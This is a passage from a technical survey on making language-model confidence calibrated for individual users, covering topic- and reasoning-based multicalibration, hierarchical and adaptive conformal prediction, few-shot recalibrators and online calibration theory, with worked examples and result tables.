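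They also ran a simulation with prompts in ten bands of difficulty and a target failure rate of 10%. A single threshold led to too many failures on hard prompts and was stricter than necessary on easy ones, while the prompt-dependent threshold kept the failure rate near the target in every band. The difficulty of the simulated prompts was known, but for real prompts the protection depends on finding features that track difficulty.

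### When a topic is too coarse

Topics are the most obvious groups for language models, but averaging over a topic can hide large errors. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers ran the patching algorithm using clusters of embeddings as topics, with 39 clusters for MMLU. For new answers about computer security with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the topic looked well calibrated.

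They next divided these answers by whether the model had seriously considered more than one answer in its reasoning.

| Computer-security answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other answers | 76.4% | 90.6% |

Confidence was almost the same in both parts, but it was about 26 points too high in one and 14 points too low in the other. A security specialist whose questions usually make the model hesitate could find half of its answers wrong, while a student with routine questions could find only one in ten wrong. The second part had 53 answers, and the percentages imply that the first had 34. The difference in accuracy is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers chose this case as an illustration, and most topics may show smaller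 differences.

To correct such errors, the researchers added groups based on ten yes/no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A second language model answered these questions from the reasoning alone. The Brier scores on new answers were as follows.

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
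| None (ordinary binning) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction compared with topics alone | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

On three of the four benchmarks, using only the reasoning groups worked almost as well as using both reasoning and topic groups. On PopQA, topics mattered more. The researchers suggest that the errors depend on how the model reasons as well as on what the question is about.

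Adding the reasoning groups left calibration within topics about the same, and still imperfect. In the worst PopQA topic, the average squared gap was 0.096, a typical gap of about 31 points, though small samples inflate this figure. The added groups combine all topics, so the method doesn't guarantee calibration for hesitant answers about computer security, which would need their own smaller group.

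All these methods need graded queries that resemble the user's own. When the researchers fitted corrections on one benchmark and applied them to another, corrections based on both topics and reasoning did better than those based on topics alone in all twelve pairings, and better than no correction in eleven. The exception was the correction fitted on PopQA and applied to MMLU, which raised the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.269. The correction based on topics alone raised it to 0.432. Qwen3-8B answers only 21% of PopQA questions correctly but 83% of MMLU questions, so a correction fitted on PopQA makes its confidence far too low on MMLU. If a user's questions are absent from the graded data, no reweighting of those data can represent that user, and no choice of groups can fix this.

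## Predicting for a new user from other users' data

Grouping graded queries by content doesn't account for who sent them, but a provider usually knows which queries came from the same account. It can use this to measure how much the model's accuracy varies between users and to give a guarantee for a new user, though the guarantee holds only on average over new users.

### Users first, then queries

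Suppose we draw users at random from a population, then draw queries and correct answers from each user's own distribution. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) introduced the first conformal methods for data of this kind, such as several measurements on each of many patients. The paper distinguishes predicting for a new person from predicting again for someone already in the data.

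Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't work if it pools everyone's queries, because the pooled queries aren't exchangeable, meaning that reordering them changes their joint distribution. Suppose the data contain fifty queries from a tax lawyer, and the next query comes from a new user who asks about cooking. Swapping this query with one of the lawyer's would put a cooking question among 49 tax questions, which is much less likely than the original order.

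Pooling also gives heavy users most of the influence. In the earlier example where 1% of users sent half of the queries, pooled accuracy was 90%, but accuracy averaged over users was 85.1%, which is much closer to what a new user would probably get.

### Equal weight for every user

Lee and colleagues avoid both problems with hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP). It assumes only that reordering whole users, or reordering the queries within one user, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. It scores graded queries as ordinary conformal prediction does, for example by one minus the model's probability for the true answer.

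Let K be the number of users in the calibration data, and let F_k(t) be the share of user k's scores that are at most t. The threshold T is the smallest t for which

(F_1(t) + … + F_K(t)) / (K + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The prediction set for a new user's query contains every candidate answer with a score of at most T. If no t is large enough, T is infinite and the set contains every candidate answer. Each user contributes 1/(K + 1) to the sum, however many queries they sent. The remaining 1/(K + 1) belongs to the new user, whose scores are unknown, so the formula treats them as infinite.

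Suppose there are three calibration users and the target is 60%.

| User | Graded queries | Scores | Weight of each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.20 | 1/80 |
| B | 2 | 0.40, 0.70 | 1/8 |
| C | 3 | 0.35, 0.55, 0.80 | 1/12 |

A's scores have a total weight of 25%. Adding the other scores in increasing order raises the total to 33% at 0.35, 46% at 0.40, 54% at 0.55 and 67% at 0.70. The threshold is therefore 0.70, and the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

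Ordinary conformal prediction on the 25 pooled queries would set the threshold at the 16th smallest score, 0.16. This threshold covers 16 of A's 20 queries but none of B's or C's, so coverage averaged across the three users is 27%. If A had sent 20,000 queries with similar scores, the pooled threshold would still depend almost entirely on A, and the HCP threshold would still be 0.70.

The proof that HCP covers a new user's true answer with probability at least 1 − α has three steps.

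1. Imagine that the new user's scores are known as well. Because of the two kinds of exchangeability, the new query is equivalent to one chosen by picking one of the K + 1 users at random and then one of that user's queries at random.
2. A query chosen this way has a probability of at least 1 − α of scoring no higher than the matching percentile of all K + 1 users' scores, with equal weight for each user.
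3. Treating the new user's unknown scores as infinite can only raise the threshold, so coverage can't fall.

If no two users share a score, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). The 2/(K + 1) term comes partly from the infinite scores and partly from the jumps in total weight from one score to the next. The bound depends on the number of users, not the number of queries. It allows coverage to exceed the target by up to 2 percentage points with 99 calibration users and 0.2 with 999. With three users, as in the example, it allows 50 points, which is too loose to be useful. A 90% target needs at least nine users for a finite threshold, however many queries each has sent.

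Dunn and colleagues had proposed several other ways to set the threshold. One, which they call subsampling once, applies ordinary conformal prediction to a single random query from each user. This is valid but discards most of the data. Another averages the users' score distributions, as HCP does, but reserves no weight for the new user. Lee and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with a target of 80%, using half of the groups for calibration.

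| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration groups | Interval width | Coverage, 50 calibration groups | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 5.4 | 81.3% | 3.8 |
| Averaged distributions | 76.6% | 4.4 | 79.5% | 3.7 |
| Subsampling once | 81.8% | 4.8 | 80.5% | 3.9 |

Subsampling once did well on average, but its results varied more from one sample to another. Dunn and colleagues also proposed repeating the subsampling many times and combining the results. They could guarantee only 1 − 2α coverage for this version, but Lee and colleagues showed that it is a form of HCP, which raised the guarantee to 1 − α.

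### The promise is an average over users

HCP guarantees coverage for a user drawn at random. A 90% guarantee can hold even if coverage is 95% for nine tenths of users and 45% for the rest. Users in the second group get half the coverage the guarantee seems to offer, and asking more questions won't raise their coverage.

Because every user counts equally, coverage over all queries can also be lower than the target. If the users with 45% coverage send half of all queries, only 70% of queries are covered. A provider that wants to limit total errors would prefer to weight by query, while someone about to sign up should care more about the average over users.

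No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each new user without graded answers from that user, unless its prediction sets are nearly useless. The proof for single inputs also works here if the hidden exception is a tiny group of users for whom some unlikely answer is right. The calibration data will almost certainly include none of them, and their ungraded queries can look just like other people's. To guarantee them 90% coverage, the method must therefore include that answer at least 90% of the time for everyone, and the same argument applies to every other answer.

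Unlike a single input, a user can have many graded answers in the data, so a provider can use the data to estimate how much users differ. Suppose that when a model gives 90% confidence, it is right 95% of the time for four fifths of users and 70% of the time for the others. With enough graded answers from enough users, the provider could estimate both figures and the size of each group. But if the two groups send similar queries, it couldn't tell which group a new user belongs to, and no single confidence would be right for both.

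The provider could at least limit the inequality. HCP² uses pairs of outcomes for the same input. Applying it to pairs of queries from the same user would penalise variation in miss rates between users, but the prediction sets would be larger.

### Equal error rates for nearly everyone

Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, do obtain a guarantee for nearly every new person, but it concerns equality and not accuracy. They assume that each person faces many yes/no classification tasks, such as admission decisions at many schools. A person's error rate is the share of tasks on which the classifier is wrong about them, averaged over the distribution of tasks. The condition, average individual fairness, requires a common error rate γ such that

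P(|error rate of person x − γ| > α) ≤ β.

All but a fraction β of people must therefore have an error rate within α of γ. The learning algorithm keeps a weight for each person in the training data. In each round, it trains a classifier for every task, then changes the weights of people whose error rates are too far from γ. The final classifier for each task picks at random among that task's classifiers from all the rounds.

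Kearns and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for new people and new tasks, with 6α and 2β in place of α and β, if the training data contains enough people and tasks. The method requires labels for the people in the training data when a task is new, but no labels when a person is new.

This is possible because the algorithm can always make people's error rates more equal by making more mistakes. Random guessing satisfies the condition because it gives everyone an error rate of 50%. Suppose a classifier is wrong 5% of the time for most people and 30% of the time for the rest, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. Replacing 80% of its decisions with coin flips reduces the gap from 25 points to 5, but the error rates become 41% and 46%. If the data do distinguish the groups, the algorithm can do better by concentrating on the people it gets wrong more often.

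Kearns and colleagues tested the algorithm on census data, with 200 neighbourhoods standing in for people and 50 yes/no variables as the tasks. Stricter limits narrowed the spread of error rates but raised the average error. The algorithm did considerably better than a mix of the most accurate classifier and random guesses. Both the average error and the spread were somewhat larger on new neighbourhoods and new tasks. The dataset was too small for the theorem to guarantee anything, so the only evidence that the method generalises is empirical.

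Equal error rates across users would also allow a crude, uninformative form of user-level calibration. If the model's error rate is between 15% and 25% for 98% of users, a constant confidence of 80% is within 5 percentage points of the model's accuracy for each of those users.

### Using the new user's first graded cases

HCP can't use the new user's graded cases. The number available depends on when the prediction is made, while other users' totals don't, so adding the new user to the calibration data would break exchangeability between users. Conformal prediction on the new user's cases alone would be valid, but a 90% target needs at least nine calibration cases, plus any used to fit a predictor.

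Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) combine both sources of data in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*. Their method, GHCP, is for numerical outcomes. Suppose the new user has g graded cases.

1. Select other users who have more than g graded cases. The version tested in the experiments selects at most half of all users, choosing those with totals closest to g.
2. Pick one selected user at random as a donor and remove that user from the calibration data. Treat the new user as if they will eventually have the donor's total, N.
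3. Fit a global predictor to the users who weren't selected. For each remaining selected user and the new user, calculate a local prediction, which is the average outcome in the first g/2 cases.
4. Combine the two predictions. The local one gets a weight of (g/2)/(G + g/2), where G is the number of users in the global fit.
5. Score each user's remaining cases by their distance from the combined prediction, and choose a threshold with equal weight for each user, as in HCP. The new user's N − g future cases count as infinite.

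The borrowed total makes the new user comparable to the others, since all their totals now come from the same source. For example, suppose there are 20 other users with 21 cases each, and the new user has 20 cases. GHCP selects ten users and removes one as the donor. The nine others and the new user each get a weight of 1/10. Ten of the new user's cases go into the local prediction, which leaves ten known scores and one infinite score with a weight of 1/110, or 0.9%. HCP with ten calibration users would give infinite scores a weight of 1/11, or 9.1%, so it couldn't produce a finite interval for a 95% target.

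Mallick and colleagues prove that GHCP has coverage of at least 1 − α. If scores don't tie and there are users to select, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the expected value of 2 divided by the number of selected users. The guarantee averages over users and their first cases, so there is no separate guarantee for a new user whose first 20 cases are misleading.

Mallick and colleagues tested the method on the incomes of full-time workers in California who were born abroad and had entered the United States since 2000. The data came from the 2018 American Community Survey, and the "users" were 212 local areas. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 areas for reference and one for testing, then predicted one person's income from up to 20 others in the same area, with a target of 90%.

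| People already observed in the area | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | $523,000 |
| 5 | 97.0% | $316,000 |
| 10 | 96.3% | $248,000 |
| 15 | 95.0% | $201,000 |
| 20 | 93.8% | $175,000 |

HCP, which doesn't use the observed people, produced intervals with an average width of $531,000. With 20 people observed in the area, GHCP's intervals were 67% narrower. A method that used only those 20 people produced intervals that averaged $211,000, also wider than GHCP's, and its intervals were infinite with 15 or fewer observations.

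Some of this improvement comes from the small number of reference areas. With ten calibration areas, HCP must use the 99th percentile of the known scores to guarantee 90% coverage, which makes its intervals very wide. With 1,000 calibration users, it would need only about the 90.1st percentile, so a large provider would gain less from this part of the method. The local predictions should remain useful. In a simulation with strong differences between groups, 20 observations reduced the average interval width by 60% with local predictions and by 22% without them.

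Language models would need a different local fit because most of their answers are right or wrong rather than numerical. One option is to adjust the model's confidence by its average error on the user's first graded answers. The proof allows other fits as long as the method treats every selected user the same way.

### Where real users depart from the model

Both methods assume that new users resemble earlier ones, which may not be true. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Bing Copilot, the large shifts in overall use came mostly from new users with different habits. A threshold based on last year's users may be too low if this year's users ask harder questions.

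GHCP also assumes that the number of graded cases is unrelated to what the cases are like. For a chatbot, how much people use it would have to be unrelated to how hard their queries are. But people who get many wrong answers may give up, and heavy Copilot users differed from light users from the start. HCP lets each user's total depend on their distribution of queries. Mallick and colleagues report that moderate violations of the assumption had little effect on GHCP in their tests, but GHCP's guarantee doesn't hold when the assumption is violated.

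Both methods also assume that the order of a user's queries doesn't matter. This assumption fails if a student moves from algebra to calculus, or if an early misunderstanding causes several wrong answers in one conversation. HCP then compares a new user's first query with a mixture of other users' early and late ones, and GHCP's local fit may describe a subject the user has already left. The census experiment couldn't show this problem because the researchers put the people within each area in random order.

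### Adapting without graded answers

A user's queries are informative even if nobody grades the answers, because they show what the user is asking about, and a model's calibration can vary greatly with the kind of request. In further tests from *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, one model's ECE was 0.020 on requests in Portuguese, 0.076 on news headlines and 0.171 on financial tweets. The study recommends recalibrating with a few hundred graded items from the new domain, which is more than most individual users could supply.

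Li and colleagues instead train a second language model, the few-shot recalibrator, to predict the correction from 20 ungraded queries. They note that these can be the first few queries in a session. The recalibrator outputs a precision curve, which gives the accuracy of all answers above each confidence level.

A precision curve can be converted into the accuracy at each confidence level. Suppose 100 answers have confidence above 80%, with a predicted precision of 85%, and 60 of them have confidence above 90%, with a predicted precision of 95%. Then 85 of the 100 should be right, including 57 of the 60. The other 40, with confidence between 80% and 90%, should include 28 right answers, so their corrected confidence is 70%.

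To train the recalibrator, Li and colleagues built 20,000 slices in the same way as the 2,000 test slices. For each slice, they gave the recalibrator 20 queries without answers and trained it to reproduce the slice's true precision curve at ten confidence levels. They penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates, because trusting a wrong answer is usually worse than checking a right one. The table gives the average ECE on the test slices.

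| Method | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM2-Large, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| Temperature scaling on all subjects | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| Temperature scaling on the slice's 20 queries, with answers | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| Few-shot recalibrator, without answers | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| True curve for the slice | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

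Adjusting confidence with 20 graded answers from the slice made calibration worse, because accuracy measured on 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 points. The recalibrator did better without any answers from the slice because it had learned from many other slices how subjects relate to errors. Still, on MMLU with PaLM2-Large it achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement, and the uncorrected confidence was better on 38% of the slices.

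The recalibrator was more useful for choosing when to trust an answer. Li and colleagues used the predicted curve to find a confidence level above which at least 90% of PaLM2-Large's answers on a slice would be right. This succeeded on 85% of the MMLU slices, compared with 64% for a single curve fitted to all subjects. With five queries instead of 20, it succeeded on 81%.

These slices mixed subjects that the recalibrator had seen in training, so they were easier than a new subject would be. On XNLI, Li and colleagues also tested domains left out of training, where the success rate was 74%, compared with 63% for the single curve. The method handles only multiple-choice questions, and both language models date from 2023.

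### Later methods and newer models

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the correction to one number, the temperature. The method divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature lowers confidence. A small network predicts a temperature for each of the user's queries from the language model's internal representation of the query, and the method averages these predictions. Averaging worked slightly better than using a separate temperature for each query.

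On MMLU, Shen and colleagues left out each subject in turn and trained the network on the other 56. The temperatures it predicted for the left-out subjects lowered the average ECE of LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a small model from 2023, from 0.260 to 0.078, and ECE fell in every subject. A single temperature fitted to the other subjects reached 0.119, so correcting the model's general overconfidence produced most of the improvement. A temperature fitted to all of a subject's own graded answers reached 0.062, but one fitted to fewer than about 30 did worse than the predicted temperature. On BIG-bench, a more varied set of tasks, the predicted temperature did not clearly improve on the single one.

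In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) update the language model itself as questions arrive. Their method, SECL, prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and compares the probability of "True" with the probabilities for alternative answers. If the result differs enough from the model's stated confidence, a small update moves the stated confidence towards it. To save computation, SECL updates the model only in bursts of 50 questions, after a statistical test indicates that the kind of question has changed.

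Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on a stream of 2,000 questions that switched between four benchmarks. The ECE fell by 56–78%, from 0.170 to 0.050 for Llama 3.2-3B. But the method works only if a model's judgements of its answers are more reliable than its stated confidence, and the researchers chose models for which this was true. If a model has a firm misconception about a user's subject, it will probably judge its wrong answer to be true. The test also used 500 consecutive questions from each benchmark, far more than most people ask about one subject.

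Conformal prediction can also use ungraded queries to adapt. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to distinguish new queries from graded ones by their embeddings. Its method, DS-CP, then gives more weight to the graded queries that look more like the new ones when it sets the threshold. The researchers tested 16 open models, calibrating on one MMLU subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With a coverage target of 90%, the median coverage of ordinary conformal prediction was below target for several models. DS-CP had a higher median for every model, with only modestly larger prediction sets, and it improved coverage most where ordinary coverage was worst.

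A single user's queries would be a harder test, because most users send far fewer queries than the experiment had for each subject. DS-CP's prediction sets can also become too large to be useful if few graded queries resemble the user's. Its default setting reserves a weight of at least 1/(n + 1) for infinite scores, where n is the effective number of graded queries after weighting. When n is below 9, this weight is more than 10%, so a 90% prediction set must include every answer.

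DS-CP's guarantee is 90% minus a term for how much the scores of the weighted graded queries differ from those of the new queries. The term is small if queries with similar embeddings have similar scores. But the new queries' scores depend on their correct answers, so nobody can measure this term for a user without grading some of that user's queries.

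## Learning from one user's feedback over time

Once somebody grades some of the answers a user receives, a system can correct its confidence as that user's queries arrive. For each of T queries, it gives a confidence for its answer, then receives the grade before the next query. Several methods have guarantees that hold for every sequence of right and wrong answers, so the queries don't have to be exchangeable, resemble other people's, or keep to one subject. But the guarantees cover only an average over all T queries.

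### A sequence that defeats any fixed rule

A deterministic rule computes the next confidence from the query and the earlier results. In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no such rule can keep the ECE low on every stream. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, gives the sequence that defeats it. If p is the confidence in the next answer, the outcome is

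Y = 1 if p < 0.5, and Y = 0 if p ≥ 0.5.

Every answer with confidence below 50% is right, and every other answer is wrong. A confidence of 40% is 60 points too low, and a confidence of 70% is 70 points too high. The gap is always at least 50 points, so the ECE is at least 0.5 no matter how long the stream lasts or how the rule adjusts to past errors.

A tester with a copy of the system could produce such a stream by trying questions in advance and sending only those the system gets wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Ordinary users don't do this, but a guarantee for every stream has to cover such streams too.

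### How randomness restores calibration

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on every sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and all its earlier forecasts chooses the outcomes, as long as the opponent fixes each outcome before seeing the forecaster's current random draw. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because they thought the result couldn't be true, and that the paper appeared seven years after the first technical report.

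Hart's own short proof treats forecasting as a game.

1. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, it would know the chance of a right answer at each step. It could give that chance as its confidence, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding changes the confidence by at most 1/(2N).
2. The accuracy at each value also varies by chance. Over T queries, this adds at most ½√(N/T) to the expected error.
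3. If T is at least N³, both parts are at most 1/(2N), so the expected ECE is at most 1/N.
4. The forecaster doesn't actually know the strategy. But the game has a finite number of moves, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If there is a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, including random ones, then a single randomised strategy does equally well against all of them.

Reducing the expected error to 10 points therefore takes 1,000 queries, and reducing it to 5 points takes 8,000. For a user with 50 queries, the best choice of N gives a bound of about 26 points.

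The proof shows only that such a strategy exists, but other researchers have since found explicit procedures. Very little randomness is enough, as in V'yugin's method, which computes a deterministic forecast and then rounds it up or down at random. If the rounded forecasts are spaced Δ apart, an opponent can keep the error above roughly Δ/4, which is a quarter of a percentage point for whole-percentage forecasts.

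Coin flips can't make the confidence correct for a single right-or-wrong answer, as explained earlier, and they can't here either. They only stop an opponent from exploiting the system's next forecast. Each confidence can still be far from the true chance that the answer to its query is right.

### How fast the error can fall

Researchers usually study the total error, which is the ECE multiplied by T. Foster and Vohra's bound on this error grows as T^(2/3), and nobody improved on it for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) proved that a slightly smaller exponent is possible but gave no explicit value. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288.

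The best lower bound, also from Dagan and colleagues, has an exponent of 0.54389. It holds even if the opponent chooses the outcomes without looking at the forecasts. Dividing by T gives the error per query. The table ignores constants, so it shows only how the rates compare.

| Queries | Classical rate | Best known method | Best lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.271 | 0.268 | 0.168 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.043 |
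| 1 million | 0.0100 | 0.0095 | 0.0018 |

The recent improvement settles an old theoretical question but would make no noticeable difference to a user.

ECE is an especially hard target because tiny changes in confidence can change it greatly. On the Oakes–Dawid sequence, a system that alternates between 49.9% and 50.1% has an ECE of about 0.5, but its distance to calibration is at most 0.001.

By this measure a deterministic method is good enough. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a 2025 method whose total distance is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T queries. The average is therefore at most about 30 points after 50 queries, 6 points after 1,000 and 2 points after 10,000. Ji and Gu prove that no method, randomised or not, can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

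### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can meet Foster and Vohra's guarantee using only the earlier forecasts and outcomes, without reading the queries. So, as with the constant forecaster, calibration on one user's stream is not evidence that a system can tell good answers to that user's queries from bad ones.

Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Calibeating* that the standard calibration procedures require forecasters to ignore their expert knowledge. Foster and Hart propose a method that keeps this knowledge by replacing each forecast with how often the event has happened so far when the forecaster gave that same forecast. If a model has reported 90% confidence to one user twenty times and been right fifteen times, its next 90% becomes 75%.

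Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this correction lowers the Brier score by at least the average squared gap between the original confidence and its accuracy. The result holds for every sequence, and the method needs no randomness. The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated, but a randomised version of the method avoids this.

The correction is unreliable at first because the early averages rest on very few answers. If the model uses a confidence value n times, learning its accuracy adds at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n to the total squared error. With ten values used equally often, this adds at most 0.05 to the Brier score after 1,000 queries. After 50 queries the limit is 0.46, which is too high to be useful because always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. It would be safer to start from other users' results and let the user's own results gradually take over.

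Calibration on a stream has practical value. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that it is equivalent to having no regret, whatever the user's bounded gains and losses. So if a user always takes the best action for the stated confidence, switching to another action whenever that confidence was stated would not have done noticeably better on average over the stream.

### Adaptive conformal inference

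Prediction sets allow a simpler method. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with ordinary conformal prediction but change the threshold after each result. The system keeps a working error level, α_t, and includes every candidate answer that scores no higher than the 1 − α_t percentile of past scores. It then checks whether the set missed the true answer (err_t = 1) or contained it (err_t = 0), and applies the update

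α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. A lower level gives larger sets. One miss cancels nine hits, so the level stays steady only if the sets miss one answer in ten.

The bound on the long-run error takes three steps.

1. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level must rise. If the level exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level must fall. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
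2. Adding up the updates over T queries gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses).
3. Since the left-hand side has limits, the number of misses can't stray far from αT. The difference between the observed miss rate and α is at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

For a starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, the bound after T queries is 0.95/(0.05T), or 19/T. That is 0.38 after 50 queries and about 0.02 after 1,000.

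The sets can miss at most eight times in 50 queries, or 16%. The level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.05, so by the equation in the second step, there can be at most 0.15/0.05 = 3 more misses than the five the target allows. This rules out the 48% miss rate that a limit of 0.38 seems to allow. That limit comes from the opposite case, in which the sets miss too rarely because they are larger than necessary.

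Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step of 0.005 in their experiments. The bound after T queries is then 181/T, which is 0.18 after 1,000 queries but above 1, and so uninformative, after 50. Larger steps tighten the bound and adapt faster, but they make the prediction sets swing between too small and too large.

One experiment compared the adaptive method with a fixed-level method at predicting the daily volatility of stock prices. The fixed-level method's coverage sometimes fell far below its 90% target, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than it would have if each day's result were independent. However, the adaptive method could learn from a true outcome every trading day, and few chatbot users would check every answer.

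### Long runs of errors within a good average

The guarantee allows errors to cluster. With the same settings, a user might begin with 180 easy questions whose true answers all score so well that even very small sets contain them. The working level rises from 0.1 to 1. The user then moves to a subject where only a set with every possible answer would contain the right one. It takes 23 misses in a row to bring the level below 0, yet the miss rate over all 203 queries is still 11.3%, close to the target.

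The same thing can happen with ordinary confidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for every answer, and is right on all of a user's first 500 questions but only 80% of the next 500. Its confidence is calibrated over the whole stream, but too low in the first half and too high in the second.

A method can also meet the coverage target without learning anything. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "trivial predictor" as a baseline, which repeats a fixed cycle of the all-or-nothing sets described earlier. With a 90% target, its coverage is exactly 90% at the end of each cycle, while adaptive conformal inference only approaches the target. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues that long-run coverage is an inadequate standard because it doesn't ensure that coverage is reliable at any one time or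 that the sets are informative.

Adaptive conformal inference can behave much like the trivial predictor. If a model's scores are useless for a user's subject, the method keeps the miss rate near 10% by including every possible answer in its set most of the time. Anyone judging such a method should check the size of its sets and its coverage over short windows, as well as its overall coverage.

### Adapting faster

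Several later methods adjust the step size automatically or combine several step sizes. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) addresses a different cause of slow adaptation. Most methods keep the errors that the prediction model made at the time, so after the data distribution shifts, the threshold still depends on an outdated model's errors.

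RetroAdj works with numerical outcomes. After each new outcome, it refits the prediction model to a window of recent cases, usually the last 250. It then recalculates the error on each case in the window, using a fit that leaves that case out. Doing this directly would take hundreds of refits per step, but for certain kinds of regression, a shortcut gives the same results from a single fit. RetroAdj updates the working level in the usual way, so the long-run guarantee still holds.

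Jun and Ohn simulated 1,000 cases, with the relationship between inputs and outcomes changing abruptly after the first 250. The target was 90%. Both methods in the table used the same type of regression and the original update rule.

| Simulation | Method | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Errors kept as recorded | 95.5% | 4.13 |
| Linear | RetroAdj | 90.5% | 2.89 |
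| Non-linear | Errors kept as recorded | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| Non-linear | RetroAdj | 90.3% | 2.13 |

The intervals were 30% narrower in the first simulation and 19% narrower in the second. On data about crime, electricity prices and a share price that collapsed in 2008, the other methods' coverage dropped sharply after a change and recovered slowly, while RetroAdj's stayed nearly constant. The result depends on the window length, which the researchers had to choose in advance. Most individual users also couldn't supply enough graded cases to fill a window of 250.

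### How many graded answers a user needs

A correction for one user is worthwhile only if the data can show that the user's accuracy differs from the stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time for this user. To detect the difference with 80% probability, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the number of graded answers must be about

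n = ((1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 85.

The two square roots are the standard deviations of a single outcome at 90% and 80% accuracy, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. Larger errors take far fewer graded answers to detect. About ten are enough if the true accuracy is 50%, but about 316 are needed if it is 85%.

These figures assume that outcomes are independent once the user's long-run accuracy is fixed. Correlation that persists across a user's conversations doesn't change them, because it reflects the accuracy the user wants to measure. Correlation that lasts for only one conversation increases the number of outcomes needed. If each conversation has k queries, and outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2 beyond what the user's long-run accuracy explains, that number is multiplied by 1 + 0.2(k − 1).

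| Queries per conversation | Graded answers needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 154 | 31 |
| 10 | 239 | 24 |
| 50 | 923 | 19 |

If every query comes from the same conversation, no number is enough, because the effective sample size never exceeds five.

All these answers must also have the same confidence. A user whose answers are spread evenly over five confidence levels would need five times as many answers to check each level. The active Chatbot Arena users described earlier sent an average of 59 queries, so even with every answer graded, few of them could have detected a 10-point error at a single level.

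### Missing and selective feedback

Users often don't find out whether an answer was right. If the graded answers are a random sample, missing feedback only slows learning. With one answer in ten graded, 85 grades take 850 queries, and the bound for adaptive conformal inference after 1,000 queries is 0.19 instead of 0.019. That bound applies only to the graded answers.

However, users rarely give feedback on a random sample of answers. If a model is right 90% of the time at 90% confidence, and a user reports 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, then out of 1,000 answers the provider receives 30 reports of errors and 45 of successes. Accuracy among the reported answers is 60%, so a correction based on these reports would make a well-calibrated model 30 points underconfident.

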